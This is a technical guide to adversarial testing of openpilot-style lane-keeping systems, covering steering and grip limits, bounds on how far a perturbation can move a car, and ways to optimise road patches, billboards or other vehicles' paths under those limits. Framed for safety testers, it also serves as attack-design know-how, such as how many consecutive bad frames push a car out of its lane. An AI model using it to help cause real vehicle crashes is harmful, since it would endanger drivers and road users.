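If the wheels can turn by 32°, the steering mechanism limits how sharply the car can turn on a dry road only below about 21 km/h. At higher speeds, grip is the limit, unless software or a regulation sets a lower one. On ice, the tyres lose grip before the car reaches the 3 m/s² in Regulation 171. The regulation allows for cars failing to reach the declared value because of bad weather, different tyres or a sloping road.

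Limits on steering speed depend on driving speed in the same way. For small angles, lateral jerk is approximately v² / L times the rate of change of δ. With a steering ratio of 15, a cap of 25° per second at the steering wheel allows a jerk of 5 m/s³ at about 78 km/h and almost twice that at 108 km/h. A fixed steering-rate limit can therefore be stricter than the regulation at town speeds and looser at motorway speeds.

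The angles in the table ignore tyre slip. *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.vehicle_model* accounts for it by multiplying the required angle by 1 − s·v², where s is a slip factor that is negative for most cars. If s is −0.0007 s²/m², a value chosen for illustration, a car at 30 m/s needs 0.84° rather than 0.52° to reach 3 m/s². Capping the steering at 0.52° in a simulator that includes slip would therefore limit the car to about 1.8 m/s² and make the test too lenient. A cap on lateral acceleration itself avoids this problem.

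### Matching the limit to the question

The tester should apply every limit that the attack or fault leaves in place, and the tightest one at each moment then decides how the car moves. The steering mechanism and the tyres always count, because no software can make them stronger. The other limits depend on where the attack enters the system. For a car running openpilot, the choice looks like this:

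| Situation under test | Limits that apply besides mechanism and grip |
|---|---|
| A billboard, road patch or changed image misleads the network | All software limits in the installed version, and those in the power-steering unit |
| An attacker controls openpilot's computer | The checks in the panda and the limits in the power-steering unit |
| An attacker sends steering messages directly to the car | The limits in the power-steering unit |
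| The power-steering unit itself fails or falls under an attacker's control | None |

The power-steering unit has its own row because manufacturers usually limit the torque it accepts from assistance systems. The motor itself can be strong enough to overpower a driver.

The table omits regulatory limits because a regulation does not physically stop a car from exceeding them. They are the right limits for checking whether a system complies, and a reasonable substitute for software limits that a manufacturer keeps secret, though substituting them assumes that the software enforces them correctly.

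Comfort limits suit none of these situations. Planners use them to keep ordinary driving pleasant, but an attack or fault may push the car well beyond them. They also vary with the circumstances, since drivers accept less lateral acceleration in bends as their speed rises. Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)* lists a target of 0.1 g per second for safe driving in curves, about a fifth of the regulatory limit. A tester who treated such a target as the car's physical limit would miss most dangerous movements.

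An example shows how much the choice of limits matters. A car passes a parked lorry at 20 m/s with a 2 m gap, and for one second something steers the car towards the lorry as hard as the limits allow.

| Limits in the test | Largest sideways movement in one second |
|---|---|
| Comfort: up to 1 m/s², building up at 1 m/s³ | 0.17 m |
| Openpilot's design limit: about 2.5 m/s² from the start | 1.25 m |
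| Mechanism and dry grip: wheels turn at 0.4 radians per second, up to 8 m/s² | 3.4 m |

If a billboard misleads openpilot, the second row applies and the car misses the lorry. A test with only the hardware and grip limits would be too severe, because it would report a crash that the system as shipped could not cause within that second. If the power-steering unit fails, the third row applies and the car can hit the lorry. A test with openpilot's limits or the comfort limits would then be too lenient, because it would rule out a crash that could happen.

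On ice, with an a_max of 1 m/s², none of these causes could move the car more than about 0.5 m in that second. Testing the billboard with only openpilot's limits would overstate the movement by a factor of 2.5. But the car would also have little grip for steering back, so a test on ice needs to run longer than the one second the perturbation lasts.

When a limit is uncertain, the safer choice depends on the claim. To show that a crash is impossible, a tester should use the high end of the plausible range, since a real car with weaker tyres or slower steering would move even less. To show that a perturbation causes a crash, the tester should use the low end, so that the result does not depend on grip or steering speed that the car may not have.

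## Calculating how far a perturbation can move the car

Once a tester has chosen the limits, a short calculation gives the largest lateral deviation those limits allow. Under openpilot's 2019 steering-rate limit, an error in a single frame moves the car about a millimetre if the next frames correct it. An error can push the car over the lane line even if it lasts less than a second.

### Deriving the bound

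Suppose a car is driving straight ahead at a constant speed v when its front wheels start turning to one side at a constant rate r, in radians per second. After a time t, the road-wheel angle is

δ(t) = r·t

In the kinematic bicycle model, the heading changes at a rate of (v/L)·tan δ, where L is the wheelbase. Orosz, Vörös and Takács (2026), in *On the Handling Dynamics of Automated Vehicles*, derive this equation from the condition that each wheel moves only in the direction it points. For small angles, tan δ is almost equal to δ, so the rate is about v·r·t/L. Adding up the changes from zero to t gives the heading:

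θ(t) ≈ v·r·t² / (2L)

The car moves sideways at a speed of v·sin θ, which is about v·θ for small angles. Adding up again gives the lateral deviation:

y(t) ≈ v²·r·t³ / (6L)

The steering angle grows with t, the heading with t² and the deviation with t³, so a long error moves the car much further than a short one.

Early steering moves the car much further off course than late steering. A small turn of the wheels adds to the final deviation in proportion to the square of the time remaining, so the first half of the movement accounts for seven eighths of the total. Turning at the maximum rate from the start therefore takes the car further than any slower, later or interrupted turn. Within this model, the formula gives an upper bound on the deviation any perturbation can cause, however well optimised.

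### One corrupted frame

Sato and colleagues used the dimensions of a 2017 Toyota RAV4, which has a wheelbase of 2.65 m and a steering ratio of about 17 (16.88). Openpilot's limit of 25° per second at the steering wheel is therefore 1.48°, or 0.0258 radians, per second at the road wheels. For one frame of 50 milliseconds at 45 mph (20.1 m/s), the formula gives

y ≈ 20.1² × 0.0258 × 0.05³ / (6 × 2.65) ≈ 0.00008 m

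or 0.08 mm, compared with the maximum of 0.3 mm that Sato and colleagues give. The difference may come from how they assume the steering reaches 1.25°. If it gets there in five separate jumps, starting at the beginning of the frame, the car moves 0.11 mm. If it jumps the whole way at once, the deviation is v²·δ·t²/(2L), or about 0.25 mm, which is close to their figure.

The effect outlasts the frame because the car now points slightly to one side. If the next frame is clean and the wheels return at the same rate, they take another 50 milliseconds to straighten and keep turning the car the wrong way until then. Once they are straight, the car is 0.5 mm off its path and drifting sideways at about 1 cm per second. The drift continues until something corrects the heading, but even after ten seconds the car would be only about 10 cm off, and openpilot would have processed 200 new frames.

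Without the rate limit, the steering could jump to any angle, and a car with 8 m/s² of grip could pick up a sideways speed of 0.4 m/s in a single 50-millisecond frame, about 40 times the drift in the example. Sato and colleagues point out that the memory in openpilot's network and controller would not prevent this alone.

### Holding the maximum rate

To judge when a deviation becomes a lane departure, Sato and colleagues subtract the car's width from the lane's width and halve the result. The RAV4 is 2.13 m wide including its mirrors, so a centred car touches the line after moving 0.735 m sideways in a 3.6 m highway lane, or 0.285 m in a 2.7 m lane on a local road.

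Solving the formula for time gives

t ≈ ( 6·L·y / (v²·r) )^(1/3)

At 29 m/s (65 mph), a car whose steering keeps turning at openpilot's maximum rate reaches the highway threshold in 0.81 seconds, which is 17 camera frames and about 24 m of road. By then the steering wheel has turned by only 20° and the tyres by 1.2°, but the lateral acceleration has reached 6.7 m/s².

This is more than twice what the regulations allow, so a tester may want to cap lateral acceleration at 3 m/s² and lateral jerk at 5 m/s³. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, the standard for lane-keeping systems, gives the same values as examples. If the jerk cap applies at every instant, the acceleration takes 0.6 seconds to reach 3 m/s², and the car moves 0.18 m in that time. It then needs another 0.38 seconds at constant acceleration to cover the remaining 0.555 m.

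| Road and speed | Distance to the line | Time with the rate limit only | Time with both caps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 29 m/s | 0.735 m | 0.81 s | 0.98 s |
| Local road, 20.1 m/s | 0.285 m | 0.76 s | 0.76 s |

The caps make no difference on the local road because the car touches the line just before its lateral acceleration reaches 3 m/s². On the highway, they delay the departure by less than 0.2 seconds. These calculated times are the shortest the limits allow, and a real perturbation will usually need longer. For example, Sato and colleagues' road patch took 0.97 seconds in a highway simulation.

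The formula also gives 0.90 seconds for a 1 m deviation at 29 m/s, which matches openpilot's design figure on the *Safety* page. The match is partly luck, because the formula gives 1.15 seconds at 20.1 m/s.

Speed works differently if the perturbation covers a fixed stretch of road. Replacing t with d/v, where d is the length of the stretch, gives

y ≈ r·d³ / (6·L·v)

A test at the highest speed is not always the most severe. If a road patch could mislead the camera for exactly 20 m, it could move the RAV4 by 65 cm at 20 m/s but by only 45 cm at 29 m/s. The car responds more quickly to steering at the higher speed, but it also covers the 20 m in less time, which has the larger effect.

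### Comparing the result with a driver's reaction

Sato and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the car reaches the line within 2.5 seconds, before an average driver could respond. They took this figure from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act on it. They chose the lowest published value; British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds.

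All the times in the table are less than half of 2.5 seconds. Under both caps, the car takes only 1.7 seconds to move 2.87 m, which puts it completely outside a highway lane.

The 2.5-second figure is for braking in ordinary driving, when the driver's foot is not already on the brake. Sato and colleagues argue that taking over the steering from an automated system is similar, because the driver's hands are not actively steering. Taking over could take much longer. They cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, which discusses cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision, response times range from a fraction of a second to tens of seconds.

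A very alert driver might therefore respond before the car reaches the line. But the movement is hard to notice at first because it grows with the cube of time. On the highway, the car is 9 cm off its path after half of the 0.81 seconds, and it moves the other 64 cm in the second half.

A stricter rate limit could give the driver more time, but it would greatly slow Openpilot's steering. Keeping the highway car in its lane for 2.5 seconds would require a limit 29 times lower, or 0.86° per second at the steering wheel. Openpilot would then need more than five seconds to turn the wheel far enough for a bend with 1.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration.

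### How long an error has to last

A perturbation does not have to last until the car reaches the line. The table below covers errors of different durations on the highway at 29 m/s, with the steering turning at the maximum rate throughout each error. In the third column, the wheels then straighten at the same rate, but nothing corrects the heading. In the last column, openpilot makes a full correction at the maximum rate, turning the wheels past the centre to the other side and straightening them just as the car becomes parallel to the lane.

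| Length of the error | Deviation when it ends | Deviation 2.5 s after it began, without a heading correction | Deviation after a full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (0.05 s) | 0.2 mm | 5 cm | 2 mm |
| 4 frames (0.2 s) | 1.1 cm | 75 cm | 13 cm |
| 7 frames (0.35 s) | 5.9 cm | 2.2 m | 70 cm |
| 8 frames (0.4 s) | 8.8 cm | 2.8 m | 1.05 m |

Four bad frames are enough to take the car over the line within 2.5 seconds if the car then keeps its wheels straight instead of steering back. If it steers correctly in the later frames, it stays well inside its lane.

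After eight bad frames, the car is less than 9 cm off its path, but even a perfect correction at openpilot's maximum rate comes too late. The rate limit slows the correction as much as it slowed the error, so by the time the car is parallel to the lane again, it is 12 times as far off its path as when the correction began. A driver can correct faster because the software limit does not apply to a person turning the wheel.

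A rate limit protects against a one-frame error but not a sustained one. For this car on this highway, the limit stops being enough after roughly a third of a second. An attacker needs consecutive bad frames for about that long, or for less time if the perturbation also prevents the network from recovering.

### Where the formula becomes unreliable

The small-angle approximations change the highway deviation by less than 0.2%, because the tyres are at only 1.2° and the heading is at 5.4° when the car reaches the line. They matter more at low speed, where a car can turn a long way before its tyres lose grip. At 5 m/s, openpilot's maximum rate turns the car by about 30° in 4.6 seconds, with a lateral acceleration of only 1.1 m/s². From then on, the formula increasingly overstates the sideways movement, and its result would keep growing even while a real car drove in a circle.

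At high speed, limited tire grip can make the kinematic bicycle model inaccurate. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites a finding that the model is valid while lateral acceleration stays below 0.5μg, half of the friction limit. With a friction coefficient μ of 1, that is 4.9 m/s². The highway car passes this value after 0.6 seconds, when it has moved 0.29 m sideways, so the model is outside its valid range for more than half of the distance to the line.

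The model has no grip limit. Orosz and colleagues calculate the sideways tyre forces afterwards, as the forces needed to stop the wheels from slipping. Most real cars would therefore need a little longer than 0.81 seconds. The calculation with both caps never exceeds 3 m/s² and is more trustworthy on a dry road. On a wet road with a μ of 0.5, the valid range ends at about 2.5 m/s², so the capped calculation also exceeds it.

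The formula also assumes that the car starts out straight, with its wheels centred. For a car that doesn't, the full version is

y(t) ≈ y₀ + v·θ₀·t + v²·δ₀·t² / (2L) + v²·r·t³ / (6L)

where y₀, θ₀ and δ₀ are the deviation, heading and road-wheel angle at the start. A highway car that already points 1° towards the line reaches it in 0.66 seconds instead of 0.81. On a gentle bend, the shorter formula still works if y is the distance from the path that the car would otherwise have driven.

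The calculation also assumes that the wheels start to turn as soon as the command is given. If they start 0.1 seconds later, the car reaches the line 0.1 seconds later. The 0.735 m threshold ignores the car's rotation, although y describes the middle of the rear axle and the front of a turning car swings out further. At 0.81 seconds, the front axle has moved about 25 cm further than the rear one, so part of the car may cross the line earlier than calculated.

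### Computing a whole reachable set

The cubic formula gives a single distance for a car moving at a known, constant speed. If the starting state is uncertain, or if the car may brake while it steers, the tester needs a reachable set, usually an over-approximation.

A very simple over-approximation uses only a cap on total acceleration, a_max. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, by Althoff and Dolan, applies it to other road users, whose steering and tyres are unknown. After a time t, the vehicle must be within ½·a_max·t² of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. If a_max is 8 m/s², that distance is 1 cm after one frame and 2.6 m after 0.81 seconds. For the highway car, the cubic formula gives 0.17 mm and 0.735 m for the same times.

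The circle is therefore almost 60 times too wide for a single frame, because it allows full sideways acceleration before the wheels have turned. But it accounts for braking and accelerating, which the formula leaves out. Althoff and Dolan prove that if each of several simplified models covers everything a vehicle can do, the overlap of their reachable sets does too. A tester can thus keep the circle and cut off whatever lies beyond the cubic bound on either side, using the highest speed the car could reach in that time as v.

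Simulating the extreme cases gives the edges of the set if the model is monotone, meaning that raising a starting value or an input never lowers any later value. The small-angle model behind the cubic formula is monotone, so a single calculation at the maximum steering rate is enough. A model of a car that can brake and steer at once is not monotone. Althoff and Dolan simulated a car accelerating in several fixed directions relative to its body, some combining steering with braking. Different directions marked the edge of the set at different times, and a car that changes its direction of acceleration along the way can get further still.

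Running more simulations does not solve this. Testing every combination of high and low values takes 2ⁿ runs for n uncertain quantities. Althoff and Dolan's model of their own car has seven state variables and 13 terms for disturbances and sensor noise, so testing it this way would take 2²⁰ runs, or about a million, and would still miss inputs that vary over time. Another approach finds the edge of the set by solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a seven-variable model would need a grid of 100 trillion points.

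Althoff and Dolan instead move a whole set of states forward in steps of 0.01 seconds. Each step works as follows:

1. Replace the vehicle's equations with linear ones that are accurate near the planned path, and assume a bound on the error this causes.
2. Use the linear equations to move the current set to the end of the step.
3. Enclose the old and new sets in one convex shape, then enlarge it to cover curved paths between them, disturbances, sensor noise and the assumed error.
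4. Calculate the largest linearisation error that could occur inside this shape. If it exceeds the assumed bound, stop and treat the manoeuvre as unsafe.
5. Add the car's length, width and possible headings to find the area of road that it might occupy.

The sets are represented as zonotopes, symmetric shapes built by adding line segments to a central point. A computer can quickly add zonotopes together or apply linear equations to them, even with many variables.

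They tried the method on a Cadillac SRX that drove a double lane change at 7.5 m/s. A laptop took 4.2 seconds to compute the sets for the 7.5-second manoeuvre, fast enough to check a plan while the car was driving. The computation was too slow for an emergency, such as a child stepping into the road, where they estimate the answer must come within about 0.1 seconds.

The method can handle manoeuvres far outside the scope of the cubic formula. In *Set-Based Computation of Vehicle Behaviors for the Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Althoff and Dolan simulated a car at 15 m/s that swerves around a pedestrian with a lateral acceleration of 0.8 g while braking at 0.2 g. The computed sets showed that the car would stay on the road and miss an oncoming vehicle. All the random simulations stayed inside the sets, and their positions came close to the edges, so the over-approximation was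 fairly tight.

Unlike the cubic formula, these sets describe where a car can go while its controller follows a planned path and disturbances and sensor errors stay within stated bounds. In the Cadillac test, the bound on the measured position was 6 cm in each direction. A perturbation that shifts the perceived lane by half a metre would exceed such a bound, so the car would no longer be guaranteed to stay within the set.

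To cover an attack, the tester has to widen the bounds on sensor error or replace the controller's commands with every command that the steering limits allow. Replacing the commands makes the reachable set grow faster, because no controller steers the car back towards its path. Althoff and Dolan note that a car without a controller usually has a larger reachable set, which may need splitting into smaller pieces to limit the linearisation error.

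## Building the limits into the optimisation

The cubic formula gives the most that any perturbation could achieve under the limits. To find out what an actual perturbation achieves, a tester has to search for one under the same limits. Otherwise the search may return movements that no car can make.

### The constrained problem

Let H measure the harm, for example the lateral deviation at the end of the test. The tester looks for the perturbation η that maximises

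H(s_1, …, s_T)

subject to these conditions at every time step t:

ũ_t = N(s_t, η)

u_t = u_(t−1) + clip(ũ_t − u_(t−1), −rΔt, rΔt)

s_(t+1) = f(s_t, u_t, a_t)

|u_t| ≤ u_max and |a_t| ≤ a_max

N stands for the camera, network and controller, which together turn the car's state s_t and the perturbation into the commanded steering ũ_t. The next line is the rate limiter, where u_t is the actuated steering, r is the maximum steering speed and Δt is the length of a time step. For openpilot, rΔt is 1.25° per camera frame. The function f is the vehicle model, and a_t is the acceleration. The perturbation has its own bounds, such as the colours a printer can produce. Sato and colleagues formulate their road-patch attack this way, with the vehicle model as the constraint that links each camera frame to the next.

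If the perturbation is another vehicle's path, the tester chooses that vehicle's steering and acceleration directly, and should exclude any path the vehicle could not follow, such as one that needs 90° of steering in one frame. If an image leads to a 90° steering command to the ego vehicle, the test should trim the command, as the vehicle's actuator would. Discarding every image that led to an excessive command would lose perturbations that work on a real car.

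### Searching over control inputs

For another vehicle, the simplest method is to search over changes in steering and let the vehicle model compute the path:

u_t = u_(t−1) + w_t, with −rΔt ≤ w_t ≤ rΔt

Here the search chooses the values w_t, so every rollout satisfies the steering-rate limit exactly. The steering angle needs a separate clamp, because many permitted changes can add up to an angle beyond u_max.

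Searching over positions can break the vehicle's physical limits much more easily. If a path consists of positions 0.1 seconds apart, moving a single position by 10 cm can change the acceleration at that point by 20 m/s², more than twice what tyres can supply on a dry road.

Rollouts through a bicycle model take little compute, but over 100 time steps, the first steering change moves the end point 10,000 times as far as an equal change in the last step. A step size that suits the late inputs can therefore make the early ones overshoot. The method also doesn't work directly for a billboard or a changed image, because the tester can influence the ego vehicle's steering only through its network.

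### Projection

Projection can keep a vehicle's controls within their limits, just as it keeps pixel values in range:

P(z) = the point v in C that minimises ‖v − z‖

If C, the set of permitted candidates, gives each value its own lower and upper bound, projection onto C clamps each value to those bounds. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) use clamping to limit changes to another vehicle's acceleration and curvature (one divided by the turning radius). Their search may change each recorded acceleration by at most 2 m/s², and the result must also stay within the range found in the dataset.

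The friction circle limits braking and cornering together, so projecting onto it scales both by the same factor. If a candidate brakes at 9 m/s² and corners at 12 m/s², its combined acceleration is 15 m/s². With an a_max of 8 m/s², projection reduces the two values to 4.8 and 6.4 m/s².

A steering-rate limit is harder to project onto because the steering angles allowed in each frame depend on the angle in the previous one. Suppose the steering starts at zero and the commands for three frames are 0°, 0° and 3.75°. Openpilot's rate limiter produces 0°, 0° and 1.25°. The nearest permitted sequence is 0°, 1.25° and 2.5°, which starts turning a frame before the large command arrives. That is acceptable for another vehicle, whose driver can plan ahead, but the ego vehicle's actuator cannot respond to a command it has not yet received. A tester should therefore use the rate limiter for the ego vehicle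 instead of projecting the whole sequence.

Projection guarantees a permitted result if the computer can find the nearest permitted point. This is easy for simple bounds and the friction circle, but can be slow or unreliable when a constraint applies to the path that the controls produce. *CCFM* (2026), a method for generating collision scenarios, handles such constraints with a damped Gauss-Newton projection, which repeatedly treats the constraints as linear and limits the size of each correction.

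### Penalties and rejection

A penalty leaves the search free to break a limit but lowers the score when it does. For the steering-rate limit, the search could maximise

H − λ · Σ max(0, |u_t − u_(t−1)| − rΔt)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is easy to add and keeps the objective differentiable, but it doesn't guarantee that the result respects the limit. If each extra degree of steering change adds 5 to H and λ is 10, the best trade-off exceeds the limit by 0.25°, or 20% of openpilot's 1.25°. A larger λ reduces the excess but forces the search to take smaller steps.

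In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) use penalties to keep another car's steering, acceleration and jerk realistic. They search over its controls and compute its path with a bicycle model, which they say keeps every attack physically drivable. The bicycle model rules out sideways jumps, but the penalties only discourage excessive steering speeds, so a tester should still check the finished path against the limits. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues use penalties and also project the controls onto fixed bounds.

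A barrier is a stricter kind of penalty. Schumann and colleagues keep a vehicle within 0.9 m of its original path by adding −ln(0.9 − d) to the loss, where d is the distance from that path in metres. The term grows without limit as d approaches 0.9. If a step still lands outside, they halve it until the result is inside. The search therefore never leaves the permitted region if it starts there, though it may become very slow near the edge.

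An even simpler method is rejection, which generates candidate paths at random and discards any that break a limit. However, long paths rarely pass. If the search draws each steering change evenly from −2.5° to 2.5° and the limit is 1.25° in either direction, half of the individual changes pass, but only about one 20-frame sequence in a million does. Rejection is more practical as a second step. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) first bounds the controls, then rejects paths that hit other vehicles or leave the road.

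Random candidates also tend to miss the worst case, which often lies at the limit. Even if every draw respects the limit, hardly any sequence steers in the same direction at nearly the maximum rate in all 20 frames.

### Leaving the limits to a simulator

A tester can also run each candidate in a simulator that limits the steering, and score the path the simulated car drives. DeepManeuver, for example, alternates between simulating the car and computing the perturbation. A detailed simulator can include delay, overshoot and tyre slip, which the rate-limiter formula leaves out.

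The result is only as realistic as the simulator, and some simulators let the wheels jump to any angle. The tester should therefore record both the commanded and actual steering angles, and confirm that the actual angle never changes by more than rΔt in one step, where r is the maximum steering rate and Δt is the length of the step.

Simulation can also take a lot of computing time. Seyam and colleagues needed about 1.4 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) to render one 5.4-second scene for six cameras. They estimate that a search without gradients would have needed roughly 4,300 GPU-hours to produce 50 scenes, because it would have had to render every candidate. Most simulators also provide no gradient, so the search can use only scores.

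### How saturation removes the gradient

Even when the tester can compute gradients through the rate limiter, saturation can make them zero. A three-frame example shows how this stops a search. The steering starts at zero, the limit is 1.25° per frame, and the tester wants to push the car to the left, which counts as positive. If each steering angle lasts for one frame, the kinematic bicycle model gives a lateral deviation proportional to

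H = 2.5·u_1 + 1.5·u_2 + 0.5·u_3

As in the cubic formula, early steering counts most. Suppose the current perturbation makes the network command 6° to the right, followed by 1° to the left in each of the next two frames:

| Frame | Commanded steering | Actuated steering | Gradient of H with respect to the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6° | −1.25° | 0 |
| 2 | 1° | 0° | 0 |
| 3 | 1° | 1° | 0.5 |

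H is −2.625, so the car moves to the right. Changing the first command from −6° to −5.9° would make no difference, because the steering would still reach only −1.25°. The second command is also beyond the limit, since the steering would have to turn by 2.25° to reach it. Only the third frame, which matters least, has a gradient.

The search therefore raises the third command until it passes 1.25° and saturates too. All three gradients are now zero and the search stops at an H of −2.5, with the car still moving to the right. The best possible value is 8.75, which needs actuated angles of 1.25°, 2.5° and 3.75°.

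Zero gradients are harmless if the steering is already turning left as fast as it can, because a larger command could not help. They cause trouble when a command saturates in the wrong direction, as in the first frame.

Saturation in one frame can also increase the gradient of the frame before it. While the second frame is saturated, u_2 equals u_1 + 1.25°, so raising u_1 raises u_2 too. If the first command were −1° instead of −6°, its gradient would be 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. The tester has to compute gradients through the whole chain of frames to capture this effect.

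In an image test, the gradient continues from the steering command back to the pixels, so a frame with a zero gradient has no effect on the next change to the perturbation. A billboard that appears in all three frames would still change because of the third frame, but the first command would improve only by chance.

The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to control a machine. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) shows that projection onto a limit removes the gradient in the direction of the correction, which is the only direction when there is one control. When the researchers trained a program to balance a simulated pendulum, two of ten runs with projection never converged, compared with one of ten without limits. The loss of the gradient follows from the mathematics,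 but such a small difference in convergence could be chance.

### Restoring a useful gradient

One remedy is to optimise a substitute objective that does not depend on the limiter's output, such as the bend in the desired path that Sato and colleagues use. In the three-frame example, the search could replace each u_t in H with the command ũ_t, and the gradients would then always be 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5.

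But this substitute can prefer the wrong perturbation:

| Commands | Substitute score | H after the rate limiter |
|---|---|---|
| 20°, 0°, 0° | 50 | 3.125 |
| 2°, 3°, 4° | 11.5 | 8.75 |

The tester should therefore use the substitute only to suggest changes, and choose the final perturbation by its effect on the actuated path.

A substitute can also replace part of the system under test. Seyam and colleagues copied the path-planning part of a driving network and trained a small adapter to give it the positions of road users instead of camera images. Their search could then compute gradients without rendering video, and took about 30 GPU-hours for 50 scenes. Rendering the finished scenes took another 70. When they retrained two driving systems on the scenes made for each, collision rates on a separate closed-loop benchmark fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for one and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the other,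 which suggests that searching with the substitute had exposed real weaknesses.

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, replaced the vehicle physics of CARLA, a driving simulator, with a bicycle model. They changed the paths of other vehicles to make the ego vehicle crash, and ignored the part of the gradient that runs through the ego vehicle's network and its view of the scene. With the same amount of computation for every method, this shortcut produced collisions in 82.5% of scenarios. The full gradient produced them in 75.8%, because each step took 3.3 seconds instead of 1.9, and the best gradient-free search in 68.3%. The shortcut can't be used for a billboard, because a billboard affects the car only through the car's network.

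Another remedy replaces the clip with a smooth function. If d is the gap between the command and the present steering angle, and m is rΔt, the limiter becomes

u_t = u_(t−1) + m · tanh(d/m)

The gradient with respect to the command is now 1 − tanh²(d/m), which never reaches zero but is only about 0.0003 for the first frame of the example. The function also distorts commands within the limit, so a permitted change of 1° becomes 0.83°. The function works best when commands exceed the limit only slightly. The tester should repeat the final test with the exact limiter.

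Experience in other fields is discouraging. *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Continuous-Time Industrial Processes with Completely Unknown Dynamics* (2020) notes that such functions perform poorly in practice and attributes this to their nonlinearity. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (2015), programs learning simulated football soon saturated the smooth functions and repeated the same extreme actions at every step.

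A straight-through gradient uses the exact limiter when computing the car's movement but ignores the clip when computing the gradient. The first frame then has a gradient of 2.5 despite saturation. With a step size of 1, the search in the example reaches the best value of 8.75 after six steps.

The straight-through gradient is no longer correct, though, and it keeps increasing commands after they have reached the limit. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) calls this "action windup". If the search later needs to reverse such a command, it first has to undo all that growth. When several controls share one limit, as on the friction circle, the search can also settle on the wrong mixture of steering and braking. Walter and colleagues tried the straight-through gradient with a method that scales commands down instead of clipping them. In each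 of three tasks, one or two of ten runs failed to converge, while none failed with the correct gradient.

A penalty on the trimmed part of the command can prevent windup. Walter and colleagues add a term of the form c·(ũ_t − u_t)² to the loss, which pulls an excessive command back towards the limit. With c at 0.1 in the example, the first frame gets a gradient of 0.95 to the left, and the ordinary gradient returns once the command is within the limit. The final score should exclude the penalty, because a real actuator trims large commands without penalising the attacker.

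*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) compares two ways of training with such limits. The program either computed gradients through the limit or treated the limit as part of its surroundings and learned its effect from experience. Computing gradients through the limit suffered more from saturation, but with a suitable penalty it matched or beat the alternative in a range of tasks. This suggests that adversarial testers who have gradients should try to correct the saturation before abandoning gradients.

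Gradient-free search avoids the problem by comparing scores, but its trial steps must be large enough to get out of saturation. In the example, the first command must move by more than 4.75° before anything changes. If the search draws random changes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5°, about one try in six moves far enough in the right direction, compared with only about one in a million for a standard deviation of 1°. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also notes that random sampling eventually recovers a gradient, but that convergence can be slow.

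Some of these searches estimate a gradient from random trials. They should pair each score with the unclipped command, because using the clipped one biases the estimate. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018) gives an unbiased estimator that accounts for the clipping and has lower variance than the usual one.

Gradient-free methods suit problems with few variables. In Hanselmann and colleagues' tests with one other vehicle, random search took slightly less computing time than the gradient method to find collisions in half of the scenarios. With four vehicles, the gradient method was about a third faster than the best alternative. An image has thousands of pixels, so a tester without gradients may have to restrict the perturbation to a few adjustable shapes or colours.

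### Why clipping only the final result is not enough

A search that ignores the vehicle's physical limits can choose a plan that only works if the vehicle exceeds them, so clipping the plan at the end can make it fail.

Suppose another car has to move 3.5 m sideways within two seconds to hit the ego vehicle. Without limits, the search might return a path where the car drives straight for one second and then accelerates sideways at 7 m/s² for the next. If the tester then cuts the acceleration to 3 m/s², the car moves only 1.5 m sideways and misses by 2 m. The tester might wrongly conclude that the limit prevents the collision, when a car that accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² from the start would cover the 3.5 m in 1.53 seconds. A search with the limit in place could find this collision by starting the swerve earlier.

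In an image test, late clipping also makes the camera views wrong. The search may design a billboard for a viewpoint a metre to the left that the real car never reaches. The limiter therefore has to act in every frame, before the simulation produces the next image. Walter and colleagues similarly warn that a learned controller trained without limits may fail once a safety filter restricts it, because it never learned a permitted alternative.

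### Which method suits which test

| Test | Suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle's path, with gradients available | Bounded control inputs and a differentiable vehicle model | Whether the finished path also respects the angle and grip limits |
| Another vehicle's path, with only scores available | Bounded control inputs and gradient-free search | Whether further runs still find worse cases |
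| Braking and steering that share the tyres' grip | Projection onto the friction circle at every search step | Whether a different starting point gives a more harmful mixture |
| Paths that must stay on the road or avoid third vehicles | Rejection after bounding the controls, or a barrier | Whether enough varied candidates survive |
| Realism without a sharp limit, such as smooth driving | Penalty | Whether the result changes much with the penalty's strength |
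| Image, billboard or road patch, with gradients available | Rate limiter in every frame, with a substitute objective or a straight-through gradient | Harm in a new run with the exact limiter |
| Image, billboard or road patch, with only a simulator available | Limits in the simulator and gradient-free search over a few variables | Recorded commanded and actuated steering |

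## Image perturbations generated with the vehicle's motion in the loop

A perturbation that steers a car off its path also changes the images the camera captures next. A tester who computes a billboard or road patch from a recorded drive fits it to the viewpoints on that drive, so it may stop working once the car leaves them. Von Stein and colleagues point out the paradox that such a perturbation becomes less effective the further it pushes the car.

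Two methods update the camera views while searching for a perturbation. Sato and colleagues' DRP (dirty road patch) method predicts the car's path with a bicycle model and alters recorded images to match. DeepManeuver drives a simulated car past a billboard and takes new pictures on the way.

### How DRP predicts the camera views

DRP needs one recording of a normal drive along the target road. In each round of the search, it goes through the recording frame by frame:

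1. Convert the recorded frame into a bird's-eye view and draw the current patch on the road.
2. Shift and rotate this view to match the position and heading that the car would have under attack.
3. Turn the result back into a camera image, crop it, and run openpilot's network and controller on it.
4. Feed the steering decision into the kinematic bicycle model to get the car's position and heading at the next frame.

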